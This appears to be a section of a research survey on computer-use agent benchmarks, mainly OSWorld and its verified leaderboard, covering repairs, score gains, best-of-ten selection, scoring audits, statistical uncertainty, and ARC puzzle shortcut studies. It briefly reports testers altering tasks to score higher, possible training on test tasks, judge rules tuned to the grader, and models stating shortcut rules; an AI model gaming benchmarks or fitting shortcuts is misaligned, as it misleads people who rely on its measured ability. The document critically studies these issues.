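These rows mix single models with frameworks that combine several, so they make the improvement in individual models look smoother than it was. Anthropic's Sonnet models give a more consistent series because the verified leaderboard lists all of them at 100 steps and without a separate channel for running code. Their scores doubled in about a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6%, Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9%, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026.

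### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

Before releasing OSWorld in 2024, XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking the tasks in four rounds. Companies and research groups still found about 300 problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them for OSWorld-Verified. Some of the reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Simular, whose systems the benchmark ranks.

Many faults came from the live web. Shopping sites blocked the agents as bots, and speedtest.net removed the export button that one task required. Other tasks failed during set-up, before the agent acted. In one, the set-up pressed the down-arrow key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading.

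The remaining faults concerned what counted as a correct answer. One task asked the agent to join two data files without specifying what to do with the second header row, and the script accepted only one of the reasonable results. Another asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, and it shouldn't matter whether the empty line between them changes too. The designers had also labelled customising the VS Code background as impossible, but models then found an extension that did it.

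XLANG Lab replaced some websites, routed others through proxy servers, made the set-up wait for programs to load, and rewrote scripts to accept several correct results. It also standardised how people run the test. Testers had previously used their own computers, whose speed could affect the score, and some had altered tasks to score higher. The new version runs on up to 50 virtual machines at once in Amazon's cloud, which cuts a full test from more than ten hours to less than one. To appear on the verified leaderboard, a developer must let XLANG Lab run the agent or be a "trusted institution" that shares its records of the runs.

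Scores from before and after July 2025 are not strictly comparable, because a scoring script that accepts a second correct answer can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. XLANG Lab writes that it mainly changed the scripts and reworded tasks only when necessary, but Epoch AI reports that most of the instructions changed too.

Some models scored lower on the repaired version than on the original, and others scored higher. OpenAI's Operator model scored 32.6% at 50 steps on the original, and XLANG Lab measured 31.3% on the repaired version for the model OpenAI offered to developers. Alibaba had reported 8.8% for its Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which reached at most 5.0% in XLANG Lab's tests. ByteDance's UI-TARS-72B-DPO rose from 24.6% in its developers' paper to 25.8%, both at 50 steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored higher on the repaired version. The harnesses also differed, so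 these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the repair.

### What raised the scores

In 2024, most of the failures that Xie and colleagues examined involved clicks in the wrong place. Developers addressed this by training models on screenshots paired with the correct action. XLANG Lab attributes the success of two specialised models, UI-TARS and OpenCUA, mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers.

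A general model can also rely on a small one for this skill. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone at 100 steps. When o3 decided what to do and Jedi-7B, a small model trained for GUI grounding, located the targets on the screen, the pair scored 51.0%. Some of the 28-point gain may come from the software that connects the two models, but its size suggests that o3 could already plan many tasks that it failed because it couldn't click in the right place. Anthropic also raised the image resolution limit in Claude Opus 4.7 to more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models accepted, and it recommends the higher resolution for agents that read dense screenshots.

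Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own attempts. The model tries a task in a virtual machine, a script checks the result, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. OSWorld's execution-based evaluation suits this method because the scripts that score tests can also score practice attempts. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a version that runs on large numbers of cloud machines. After each round, the developers look for the kinds of task the model still fails and update the practice material accordingly.

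*SCALECUA* (2026) reports that training Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on generated practice tasks with automatic checks raised its OSWorld score from 41.8% to 68.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9%. The trained model completed only 48.1% of workflows that involve several programs. Such training can also teach a model details specific to the test, such as the quirks of LibreOffice on Ubuntu, so a gain on OSWorld may overstate the gain on other computers.

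Agents also got more time. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives 15, 50 and 100 steps as the usual limits on OSWorld. The verified leaderboard shows what the extra steps are worth:

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI's Operator model | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
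| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps improved every system's score. Beyond 50, Sonnet 4 and the Operator model gained nothing, while the others kept improving, probably because they were better at noticing and correcting mistakes. Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9, and 20 of those points depended on having more than the 15 steps that Xie and colleagues allowed in 2024. With 15 steps, it scored three and a half times as high as GPT-4 had, so longer limits explain less than half of the rise.

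Finally, many frameworks let the agent write code when clicking would be slow. For example, hiding every spreadsheet row that contains "N/A" is quicker and less error-prone with a short program than by selecting rows by hand. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, measured the effect in Simular's framework, with GPT-5 as the model. The older version, Agent S2, used separate components to plan and to carry out the plan, and scored 48.8%. Merging the two raised the score to 57.9%. Adding a component that writes and runs code produced Agent S3, which scored 62.6%. The time per task fell from about 39 minutes to 15.

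Running code helps, but the best models no longer need a separate way to do it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% on the verified leaderboard using only screenshots and ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, though a model limited to these actions can still open a terminal and type commands.

### How Behavior Best-of-N works

Agent S3 first exceeded the human figure with a method that Simular calls Behavior Best-of-N, and that later versions of the paper call Behavior Judge. It exploits the fact that an agent often fails a task on one run and succeeds on the next. For each task, the system goes through these steps:

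1. **Run the task ten times.** Each run starts from an identical copy of the virtual machine. For the 72.6% score, GPT-5 controlled five runs and Claude Opus 4.5 the other five.
2. **Describe each action.** Opus 4.5 compares the screenshots before and after every action and writes down what changed. For a click, the system marks the spot on the first image and enlarges the area around it on the second. It waits three seconds before taking the second screenshot, in case the page responds slowly.
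3. **Assemble a narrative.** The descriptions from one run, with its first and last screenshots, form a short account of what the agent did.
4. **Choose.** GPT-5 reads all ten accounts together, as a multiple-choice question, and picks the run that best fulfils the request.
5. **Score the chosen run.** OSWorld's script checks only that run. The judge never learns what the script would say.

In a test with ten runs by the smaller GPT-5 Mini, the average run scored 49.8%. A judge that picked runs by rating each one separately from 1 to 5 reached only 50.4%, while a judge that compared the runs with each other reached 60.2%.

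The gain depends on the tasks where some runs succeed and others fail. If *A* is the number of tasks that every run solves, *M* the number with mixed results, and *a* the share of mixed tasks on which the judge picks a successful run, then:

> score = (A + a × M) ÷ 361

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on each task and found 159 mixed tasks, which some runs solved and others failed. The judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of these, and the total score was 69.9%, so all ten runs must have solved about 128 other tasks. Picking runs at random would have succeeded on about 62% of the mixed tasks and given an overall score of 62.6%, the single-run average. A perfect judge would have scored about 79% overall, because all ten runs failed on the remaining 74 or so tasks.

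Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also checked by hand the 35 mixed tasks on which the judge seemed to have chosen wrongly. They concluded that OSWorld's script was at fault in most cases and that the judge's real accuracy was 92.8%. This check could only raise the figure, because they did not look for failed runs that the script had wrongly passed. In some of the 12 remaining errors, the written account was false. One account gave a colour setting of −17 as 17 because the model had missed the minus sign. In other errors, the judge chose a run with a long, plausible series of clicks over one that had finished the job with a single piece of code.

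### Ten runs against one

The students who set the 72.36% human baseline apparently had one scored attempt at each task. On single runs, Agent S3 averaged 62.6% with GPT-5 and 66.0% with Opus 4.5, still at least six points below the students.

The 72.6% arguably still counts. The system submits one result per task without knowing whether it will pass, just as a student does. A student can also undo a mistake or start again within an attempt, and nobody would object to an agent that checked its own work. Choosing among ten runs is a way of doing that, though it takes a lot of computation. The internal procedure hardly matters if the question is whether some machine system can do these tasks as reliably as the students.

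The procedure requires ten identical computers, but a person's desktop isn't easy to copy. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that parallel runs can interfere with each other when a task involves email, cloud storage or a shopping cart. If all ten runs send an email, the recipient gets ten copies, even though the judge selects only one run. One GPT-5 run cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost about $7 per task before any judging. The median run took 626 seconds, while people needed a median of 112.

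The 72.6% is therefore unfair to the students as a comparison between one human attempt and one machine attempt. A fairer comparison would give each task to ten students and let a judge choose among their results, but nobody has tried this. The human score would probably rise, unless the students all failed on the same tasks.

The margin between 72.6% and 72.36% was also less than one task out of 361, and the developers' choices could easily have added more than that. They tried 11 combinations of models on the same OSWorld tasks, with four runs each, and used the best one for the final test. Some of the judge's written instructions also seem to be based on OSWorld's scripts. One rule requires the agent to close Chrome's settings tab so that changes take effect. Another favours a run that declares the task impossible if the alternative fails too, which helps on a benchmark with 30 impossible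 tasks. But with three runs, the method also raised Agent S3's score on other benchmarks, from 50.2% to 56.6% on Windows Agent Arena and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld.

### Who passed 72.36% first

Simular announced in December 2025 that its agent was the first to surpass the human threshold. Two months earlier, AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) had claimed 76.26% for OSAgent. Which system was first depends on what one requires of the result:

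| Requirement | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published claim | OSAgent | October 2025 | 76.26% |
| Listed on the verified leaderboard | Agent S3, best of ten runs | December 2025 | 72.6% |
| Listed there, with one run per task | HIPPO Agent | February 2026 | 74.5% |
| Single model from a large laboratory, maker's own test | Claude Opus 4.6, then GPT-5.4 | February–March 2026 | 72.7%, 75.0% |
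| Single model, listed on the verified leaderboard | Kimi K2.6 and Holo3 | 20 April 2026 | 73.1%, 80.4% |

OSAgent has the earliest claim to passing the human figure, but the weakest evidence. AGI, Inc. describes it as one model trained end to end, so it would also be the first single model to pass. But the company ran the test itself, and the verified leaderboard does not list the result. AGI, Inc. also writes that it trained OSAgent on "hundreds of thousands of synthetic and OSWorld tasks". If these included the benchmark's own tasks, the score partly reflects practice on the test. They might instead have been new tasks in OSWorld's format, which would be much less of a problem.

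HIPPO Agent, which Lenovo built around Opus 4.5, is the first entry on the leaderboard that passes the students without choosing among several runs. It is still a framework with a separate way to run code. Single models passed the students later, and the dates for the large laboratories are less certain than the scores. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Opus 4.6 on its page for Project Glasswing, which it announced in April 2026, although the model came out in February. If Anthropic had the same score at release, Opus 4.6 beat the students by about one task, and did so before GPT-5.4.

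Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot AI, and Holo3, from France's H Company, entered the verified leaderboard on the same day in April. Holo3's score of 80.4% is more convincing because it is eight points above the human figure and averages two runs.

The first result run by an outside party is harder to identify. A leaderboard score can be based on records the developer supplied, and Yutori's copy does not show who ran each test. Agent S3's entries match Simular's paper to the decimal, including an average over ten runs, which suggests that both report the same runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues say they ran these on rented machines, so XLANG Lab may have checked Simular's data without repeating the test. There is better evidence of a separate run for Claude Fable 5, which the leaderboard lists at 86.0% on 1 August 2026, while Anthropic's own five-run average is 85.0%. By then the lead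 over the students was so large that a difference of a few points would not have changed which scored higher.

### How a tool fix moved Opus 4.7

Anthropic first reported a score of 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to LLM Stats, a site that compiles model scores. Six weeks after the model's release, its score was 82.8%, a gain of about 17 tasks. The gain came from changes to the harness. According to Vellum, a software vendor that cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had fixed a bug in the zoom tool and raised the model's token limit. Nobody has published how much each change contributed.

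The fix also changes how much Opus 4.8 appears to improve. LLM Stats compares its 83.4% with the older 78.0%, a gain of 5.4 points, and notes that the harness changed. Compared with 82.8%, the gain is 0.6 points, or about two tasks.

Scores for two other Claude models rose in the same way. Mythos Preview went from 79.6% to 85.4% in Anthropic's reports. Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on the verified leaderboard, just below the students' 72.36%, and 78.5% on Anthropic's revised harness. Sonnet's two scores also come from different testers, but when a model is this close to the human figure, the software around it can determine whether it scores above or below that figure.

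## 2025–2026: audits of the OSWorld score

OSWorld scores need careful reading because of the tasks and scoring scripts, as well as changes to the harness. Several groups have examined the tasks and scripts in detail.

### What the tasks require

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld in 2025, after XLANG Lab had repaired it. One reviewer classified every task and a second checked a random sample.

Most OSWorld tasks are short. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote down a human sequence of actions for each of the 369 tasks. Using their counts, Epoch AI puts the median at six steps, where a step is one click, text entry or keyboard command. For example, filling the background layer of an open image with green takes six steps. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps, and 5% more than 50. One of the longest tasks, marking a set of multiple-choice English exams and entering the detailed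 scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104 steps.

About 15% of OSWorld tasks require only a terminal. Another 30% are meant to be done with menus and buttons, but a script can do much of the work, such as filling every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. An agent that writes good scripts but uses menus poorly could therefore pass up to about 45% of the benchmark. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for spreadsheets even though its harness gave it no separate way to run code.

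Vaguely worded tasks are harder to count because reviewers can disagree about which ones are too unclear. One request begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right". This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the request covers, several boxes form a single group. One reviewer thought the task was hopelessly unclear, while the other guessed the reading that the script accepts. The reviewers noticed that people who knew the usual standards for slides, images or code found fewer tasks hopelessly unclear. Guessing what someone wants is a useful skill in an assistant, but an agent that operates the program perfectly can still fail these tasks by guessing wrong.

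### Errors in both directions

Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks, a rate it considers normal for an AI benchmark. Some of these errors lower scores. In a car-hire task, the request gives only the dates, but the scoring script also requires both times to be noon. In another task, the reference answer for a median price is 24.93, while Epoch AI calculates 25.27. Other errors raise scores. In one task, a user whose spreadsheet is zoomed to 260% asks to zoom out "a little bit", and the script accepts any smaller zoom, even an unreadable 10%.

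Abhyankar and colleagues report that they performed their sequence for every task and got a passing score each time. This need not contradict a 10% error rate. They could consult the benchmark's reference files to find out what a script checked for when the request left it open, whereas an agent normally has only the request.

Because Epoch AI examined the version that XLANG Lab had repaired, its findings show what was left:

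| Finding | Effect on the score | Position after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts that accept too much | Too high | XLANG Lab rewrote many scripts, but some lax ones remain |
| Shortcuts through the terminal or a script | Too high as a measure of mouse and menu skills, fair as a measure of finished chores | Still allowed; the leaderboard marks entries with a separate way to run code |
| Scripts that accept too little, and wrong reference answers | Too low | Fewer than before, but some remain |
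| Vague instructions | Too low for an agent that makes a different reasonable guess | XLANG Lab reworded some tasks |
| Live web data | Usually too low, because a changed site can block the task | About 10% of tasks still depend on it |
| Continuing changes to the tasks | Later scores look better if the changes make tasks easier | About 10% of instructions have changed since the repair |

Tasks that rely on live web data can become impossible to pass when a site changes. One task asks for the cheapest hotel in New York next weekend, and its grading script looks for page elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, no agent can pass.

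The best score on Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, 90.2%, is about 35 tasks short of perfect. That is close to the number of faulty tasks, since a 10% fault rate would mean about 36 of the 361. The leaderboard lists only totals, so the agent may have failed the faulty tasks or sound ones. If most of the tasks it failed were faulty, OSWorld can measure almost no further improvement.

### Failures that were not failures

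Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, judged every run from the recorded actions and screenshots. Two groups of people who had not seen the models' judgments then judged 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed.

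| Benchmark | Failures re-examined | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks | Verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (forms in business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

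The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. For OSWorld alone it is wider, from about 10% to 29%, because the sample is small. One broken OSWorld task is to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery.

These runs are difficult to judge. On the 104 runs that people also judged, Claude marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one of the human groups marked 20.2% as wrong. Good records help. GPT-5.5 found 14 cases of rejected valid work with screenshots but only 8 without them.

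If an agent scores 75% on OSWorld and 17.5% of its failures are wrongly marked, correcting them would add 4.4 points. But Dong and colleagues did not examine any passes, and the zoom task shows that some passes are undeserved. If about 6% of the agent's passes were wrongly marked, the two kinds of error would cancel. The audit therefore shows that the scripts often reject good work, but not whether the overall score is too low. The 17.5% also depends on which agents produced the failures. Broken tasks count against weak and strong agents alike, so they make up a larger share of a strong agent's failures.

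The audit also sorted the 122 genuine failures by the earliest decisive mistake. Failure to check or react to results accounted for 39.3%, poor planning for 35.2%, and execution errors, which include clicking in the wrong place and misusing tools, for 13.9%. The most common single mistake was repeating an action that had no effect. In WorkArena, one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same.

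In 2024, Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of GPT-4V's failures on OSWorld. Comparing this with the audit suggests that clicking has improved, but the two studies used different counting methods, and most of the audited runs were web tasks. The two AI judges also agreed only moderately on the causes of failure.

### How large a lead chance can produce

Even with perfect scripts, a score on 361 tasks is uncertain as an estimate of how an agent would do on similar tasks. For a score of 75%, such as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4, the standard error is:

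> √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 361) ≈ 0.0228, or about 2.3 points

The 95% confidence interval for the model's score extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, either way, from 70.5% to 79.5%. This range includes the students' 72.36%, so the model's lead of under 3 points is weak evidence that it would beat them on other tasks of this kind.

The students' score has about the same uncertainty. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.4's lead over the students is 2.6 points, plus or minus 6.4. A system therefore needs to score about 79% before its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Holo3's 80.4% and the best scores since then meet that threshold, but Agent S3's 72.6% and GPT-5.4's 75.0% are too low.

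This calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated, although the students and the agents worked on largely the same tasks. A paired comparison uses that overlap and can be sharper. McNemar's test, for example, ignores the tasks that both sides pass or both fail and looks only at those where they differ. In this invented example, an agent passes 271 of 361 tasks and the students pass 261:

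| | Agent alone passes | Students alone pass | Probability of a split at least this uneven if neither is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results mostly agree | 12 | 2 | about 1% |
| Results often differ | 60 | 50 | about 39% |

The agent leads by ten tasks in both rows, but only the first row gives good reason to think it is better. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports both kinds of statistic for a coding agent. An old version of the software passed 34 of 45 tasks, with an interval from 61.3% to 85.8%. A McNemar test against control runs on the same tasks gave a p-value of 0.62, so there was no sign of a real difference.

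A paired test of an agent against the students would require the students' result on each task, but the OSWorld paper reports only percentages for groups of tasks. Changes to the tasks since 2024 would also make some of the pairs invalid. A paired test is much easier for two agents run on the same version of the benchmark.

### The same task more than once

Agents' scores also vary from run to run, but most entries on the verified leaderboard come from a single run, which can't show how much. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for these entries only because there were no other runs to compare.

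When developers did repeat the test, scores varied by a few points. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports scores of 46.1%, 43.9% and 45.1% for three runs of its 72-billion-parameter model on OSWorld-Verified. Scores for Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs. This variation is small compared with the sampling error.

However, a model's total score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. The smallest OpenCUA model averaged 28.2% over three runs but solved 35.8% of tasks at least once, so it solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another.

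*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu et al., 2026) examined this more closely on macOS. The best combination of model and framework was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source framework that runs on the user's own computer. It solved 73.7% of tasks on a single try, 85.2% at least once in four tries, and 58.6% all four times.

If the agent had the same 73.7% chance of success on every task, independent of earlier tries, it would complete 29.5% of tasks in all four tries and 99.5% in at least one. The real results are more polarised, so the agent can do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

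The "four tries" may be four variants of a task rather than exact repeats. MacAgentBench's 676 tasks consist of four variants of each of 169 originals, with different wording, file names or dates. The four-try percentages are consistent with 99 of the 169 originals being solved every time, 45 some of the time and 25 never. If the tries were the four variants, the figures also reflect how well the agent handles small changes to a request, which is arguably closer to what a user needs.

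GPT-5.4 in the same framework solved 82.8% of tasks at least once in four runs, almost as many as Claude, but only 38.5% in all four. For a user who can't check every result, the difference in consistency between the two models matters more than the small difference in how many tasks they solved at least once.

### Time and extra steps

OSWorld's score also leaves out how long an agent takes. Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, an earlier Simular framework, with GPT-4.1 on 37 tasks. Depending on the program, 75% to 94% of the time went to model calls that planned the next step or checked whether the last one had worked. The prompt grew with every step because it included the history so far, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. One task, creating a user account with access to a single folder, took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes.

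They also compared the published runs of 16 agents with their human sequences, using a score that rewards directness:

> efficiency score = average over tasks of [1 if passed, otherwise 0] × [human steps ÷ agent's steps]

An agent that completes a task in 12 steps when a human needs six earns 0.5 instead of 1. On this measure, the score of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 28.2%. It fell to 17.4% after counting consecutive human actions as one step if they didn't require looking at the screen again.

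According to Abhyankar and colleagues, the leading agents of early 2025 took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The human sequences used for comparison are close to the shortest possible. The students tested in 2024 were new to most of the software and would surely have taken more steps too, so the ratio measures wasted steps and doesn't compare agents with ordinary users.

### Harder tasks and unfamiliar desktops

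A high OSWorld score would mean more if agents also did well on other tasks and systems. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 305 new Linux tasks to examine agents' progress in more detail. The tasks average nine subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. They use more programs than OSWorld's tasks, and 79 of them run on less common versions of Linux or with unfamiliar graphical interfaces.

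Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the new tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld. The older Opus 4.8 did slightly better on the new tasks, at 77.7%. Because these tasks are new and longer than OSWorld's, Opus 5's drop of about eight points does not measure how much OSWorld overstates its ability.

MiniMax M3, a model with openly available weights, scored 75.2% on OSWorld, above the students' score, but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, and 10.1% on the tasks with unfamiliar systems. It trailed Opus 5 by eight points on OSWorld and by 47 on OSWorld-Pro. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models are trained on little beyond the common version of Ubuntu. They had people label the agents' actions but not attempt the tasks, so OSWorld-Pro has no human score for comparison.

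An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores the tasks. Its labels matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for a second person. But a task counts only if every subgoal is complete, so one misjudgement among nine can turn a pass into a failure. Wang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that Sol's scoring placed four other models above Sol on whole tasks. However, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places by share of subgoals completed, so its scoring may still be biased toward its own family.

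MacAgentBench tests a different operating system and also shows how much the framework contributes. OpenClaw comes with "skills", ready-made recipes for particular programs. Fu and colleagues compared it with Agent S3 and with a plain baseline that had only screenshots, mouse and keyboard:

| Model and tasks | OpenClaw | Agent S3 | Plain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, recipe available | 89.4% | 84.3% | 55.9% |
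| Claude Opus 4.6, no recipe | 45.6% | 48.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4, recipe available | 77.9% | 72.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no recipe | 33.8% | 41.9% | 45.6% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its recipes. The GPT-5.4 results support this, since OpenClaw goes from 10 points above the baseline to 12 points below it on tasks without a recipe. With Claude, its gain over the baseline shrinks only slightly on those tasks, from 33.5 points to 29.4, though its lead over Agent S3 disappears.

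Without a recipe, five of the eight models did worse with OpenClaw than with the baseline. Two of the five were InternVL models that couldn't produce commands in OpenClaw's format and completed no tasks with it.

### What users preferred

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on tasks that users choose, whereas all the benchmarks above use tasks chosen by their designers. A user types a request, two anonymous agents carry it out on identical virtual machines, and the user marks whether each result is correct and which agent did better. The lab behind OSWorld built the platform, which had 2,201 votes on 12 agents after filtering.

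The votes produce Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The expected share of votes for agent A over agent B, with ties counted as half, is:

> 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Six of the agents also appear on the verified OSWorld leaderboard with the same limit of 100 steps:

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | Users' tasks marked correct | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoACT-1 | 59.9% | 41.8% | 1043 |
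| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | 52.0% | 1167 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 52.3% | 1140 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% | 38.5% | 1023 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 30.5% | 37.4% | 1064 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0% | 15.9% | 895 |

CoACT-1 had by far the highest OSWorld score of the six but only the fourth-highest user rating. Its rating implies that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to it about two thirds of the time. CoACT-1 can run code and call software tools, which helps on OSWorld, but Wang and colleagues found that agents of this kind often chose the wrong tool or used it badly on users' tasks.

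CoACT-1 received only 110 votes, so its 41.8% could be off by about nine points either way. Even at the top of that range, it would not match Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it beat by 24 points on OSWorld. All six agents date from 2025 or earlier, so this reversal in ranking may not hold for the models that later outscored the students.

The mix of tasks explains part of the reversal. When Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 user requests by whether they resembled OSWorld tasks, the ranking of the agents changed, and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like group. Users also judged more than the machine's final state. They cared most about correctness, but gave credit for useful partial progress, recovering from mistakes and asking a sensible question when a request was unclear.

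## 2023–2026: do models solve the puzzles as people do?

ARC avoids most of the scoring faults that auditors found in OSWorld, because a grid either matches the answer or it doesn't. But a correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. The solver may have used a shortcut, which is a rule that fits all the examples but isn't the one the designer intended. In this invented puzzle, the numbers are colour codes, as in the files that models receive, and 0 is black.

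```
Example 1        Example 2        Test A     Test B
before   after   before   after   before     before
3 3 3    3       4 4 4    4       8 8 8      1 1 1
0 0 0            0 0 0            0 0 0      0 0 0
1 1 1            2 2 2            5 5 5      6 6 6
```

The intended rule is to output the colour of the top stripe. A shortcut is to output the largest number. Both rules fit the examples and give 8 on test A, but on test B the intended rule gives 1 and the shortcut gives 6. A person looking at coloured stripes couldn't find this shortcut, because the picture contains no numbers.

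### ConceptARC

Researchers can detect shortcuts by varying a puzzle that a system has already solved. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) did this with the program that came second in the 2020 ARC contest. The program had solved a puzzle about moving objects to a boundary. Given three guesses at each new puzzle about boundaries, it solved only 8% of them, compared with 19% of the original ARC test set. Its success on that first puzzle was therefore not evidence that it had grasped the concept.

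*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) tests 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 grids. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, who did far better than the machine solvers of the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4V, which could take the puzzles as pictures, did substantially worse than the text-only GPT-4.

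*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the original human data and found that people got 73% of the test grids right on the first try. In the same study, GPT-4o got 14.6% right when given the grids as text and none when given them as images.

### Intended rules and shortcuts

A study by Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, first released as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, focused on the reasoning models o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. The models received the grids as either numbers or pictures, and could run Python code in some tests but not others. They had one try at each test grid and had to state their rule in words with the answer. The people in the 2023 study had also written down their rules, but the researchers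 collected these only for correct grids.

The team sorted the rules into intended rules, shortcuts and rules that didn't fit the examples. One member classified each rule and another reviewed it. When four members independently classified 192 of the rules, pairs of members agreed on an average of 84.8% of them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated this rule. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fits every example but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. The third model, o3, proposed removing all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the examples.

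The table shows the results with Python. The percentages for intended rules include cases where the model stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid. The intended-rule percentages for text are calculated from the study's separate figures for correct and incorrect grids.

| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
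| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | at least 54% |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 beat the human score, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a shortcut or a wrong rule. Beger and colleagues put the human figure at about 7%, though they couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Excluding those raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them were shortcuts or wrong rules, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true difference could be well below 20 points.

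Accuracy on text therefore overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did, since Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced a correct grid. Some of Claude's answers failed only because of their format, and accepting other formats raises its accuracy to 59.2%.

When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Gemini stated the rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. Models often misjudged the grid's size or put an object slightly out of place. Python helped o3 most, probably because o3 could then use image-processing software. Without Python, at the same reasoning setting, no model got more than 6% of the grids right.

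Beger and colleagues found that over 90% of the stated rules matched the grids that came with them, but a model could still have found its answer in another way and explained it afterwards. The rules also varied between runs. In three runs on 48 test grids, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only a little over half the cases, so the overall percentages are more reliable than any single example.

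### How much of the difficulty is seeing the grid

Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers to puzzles shown as pictures and 77% of Gemini's. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that perception, more than reasoning, explains why models trail people on such puzzles.

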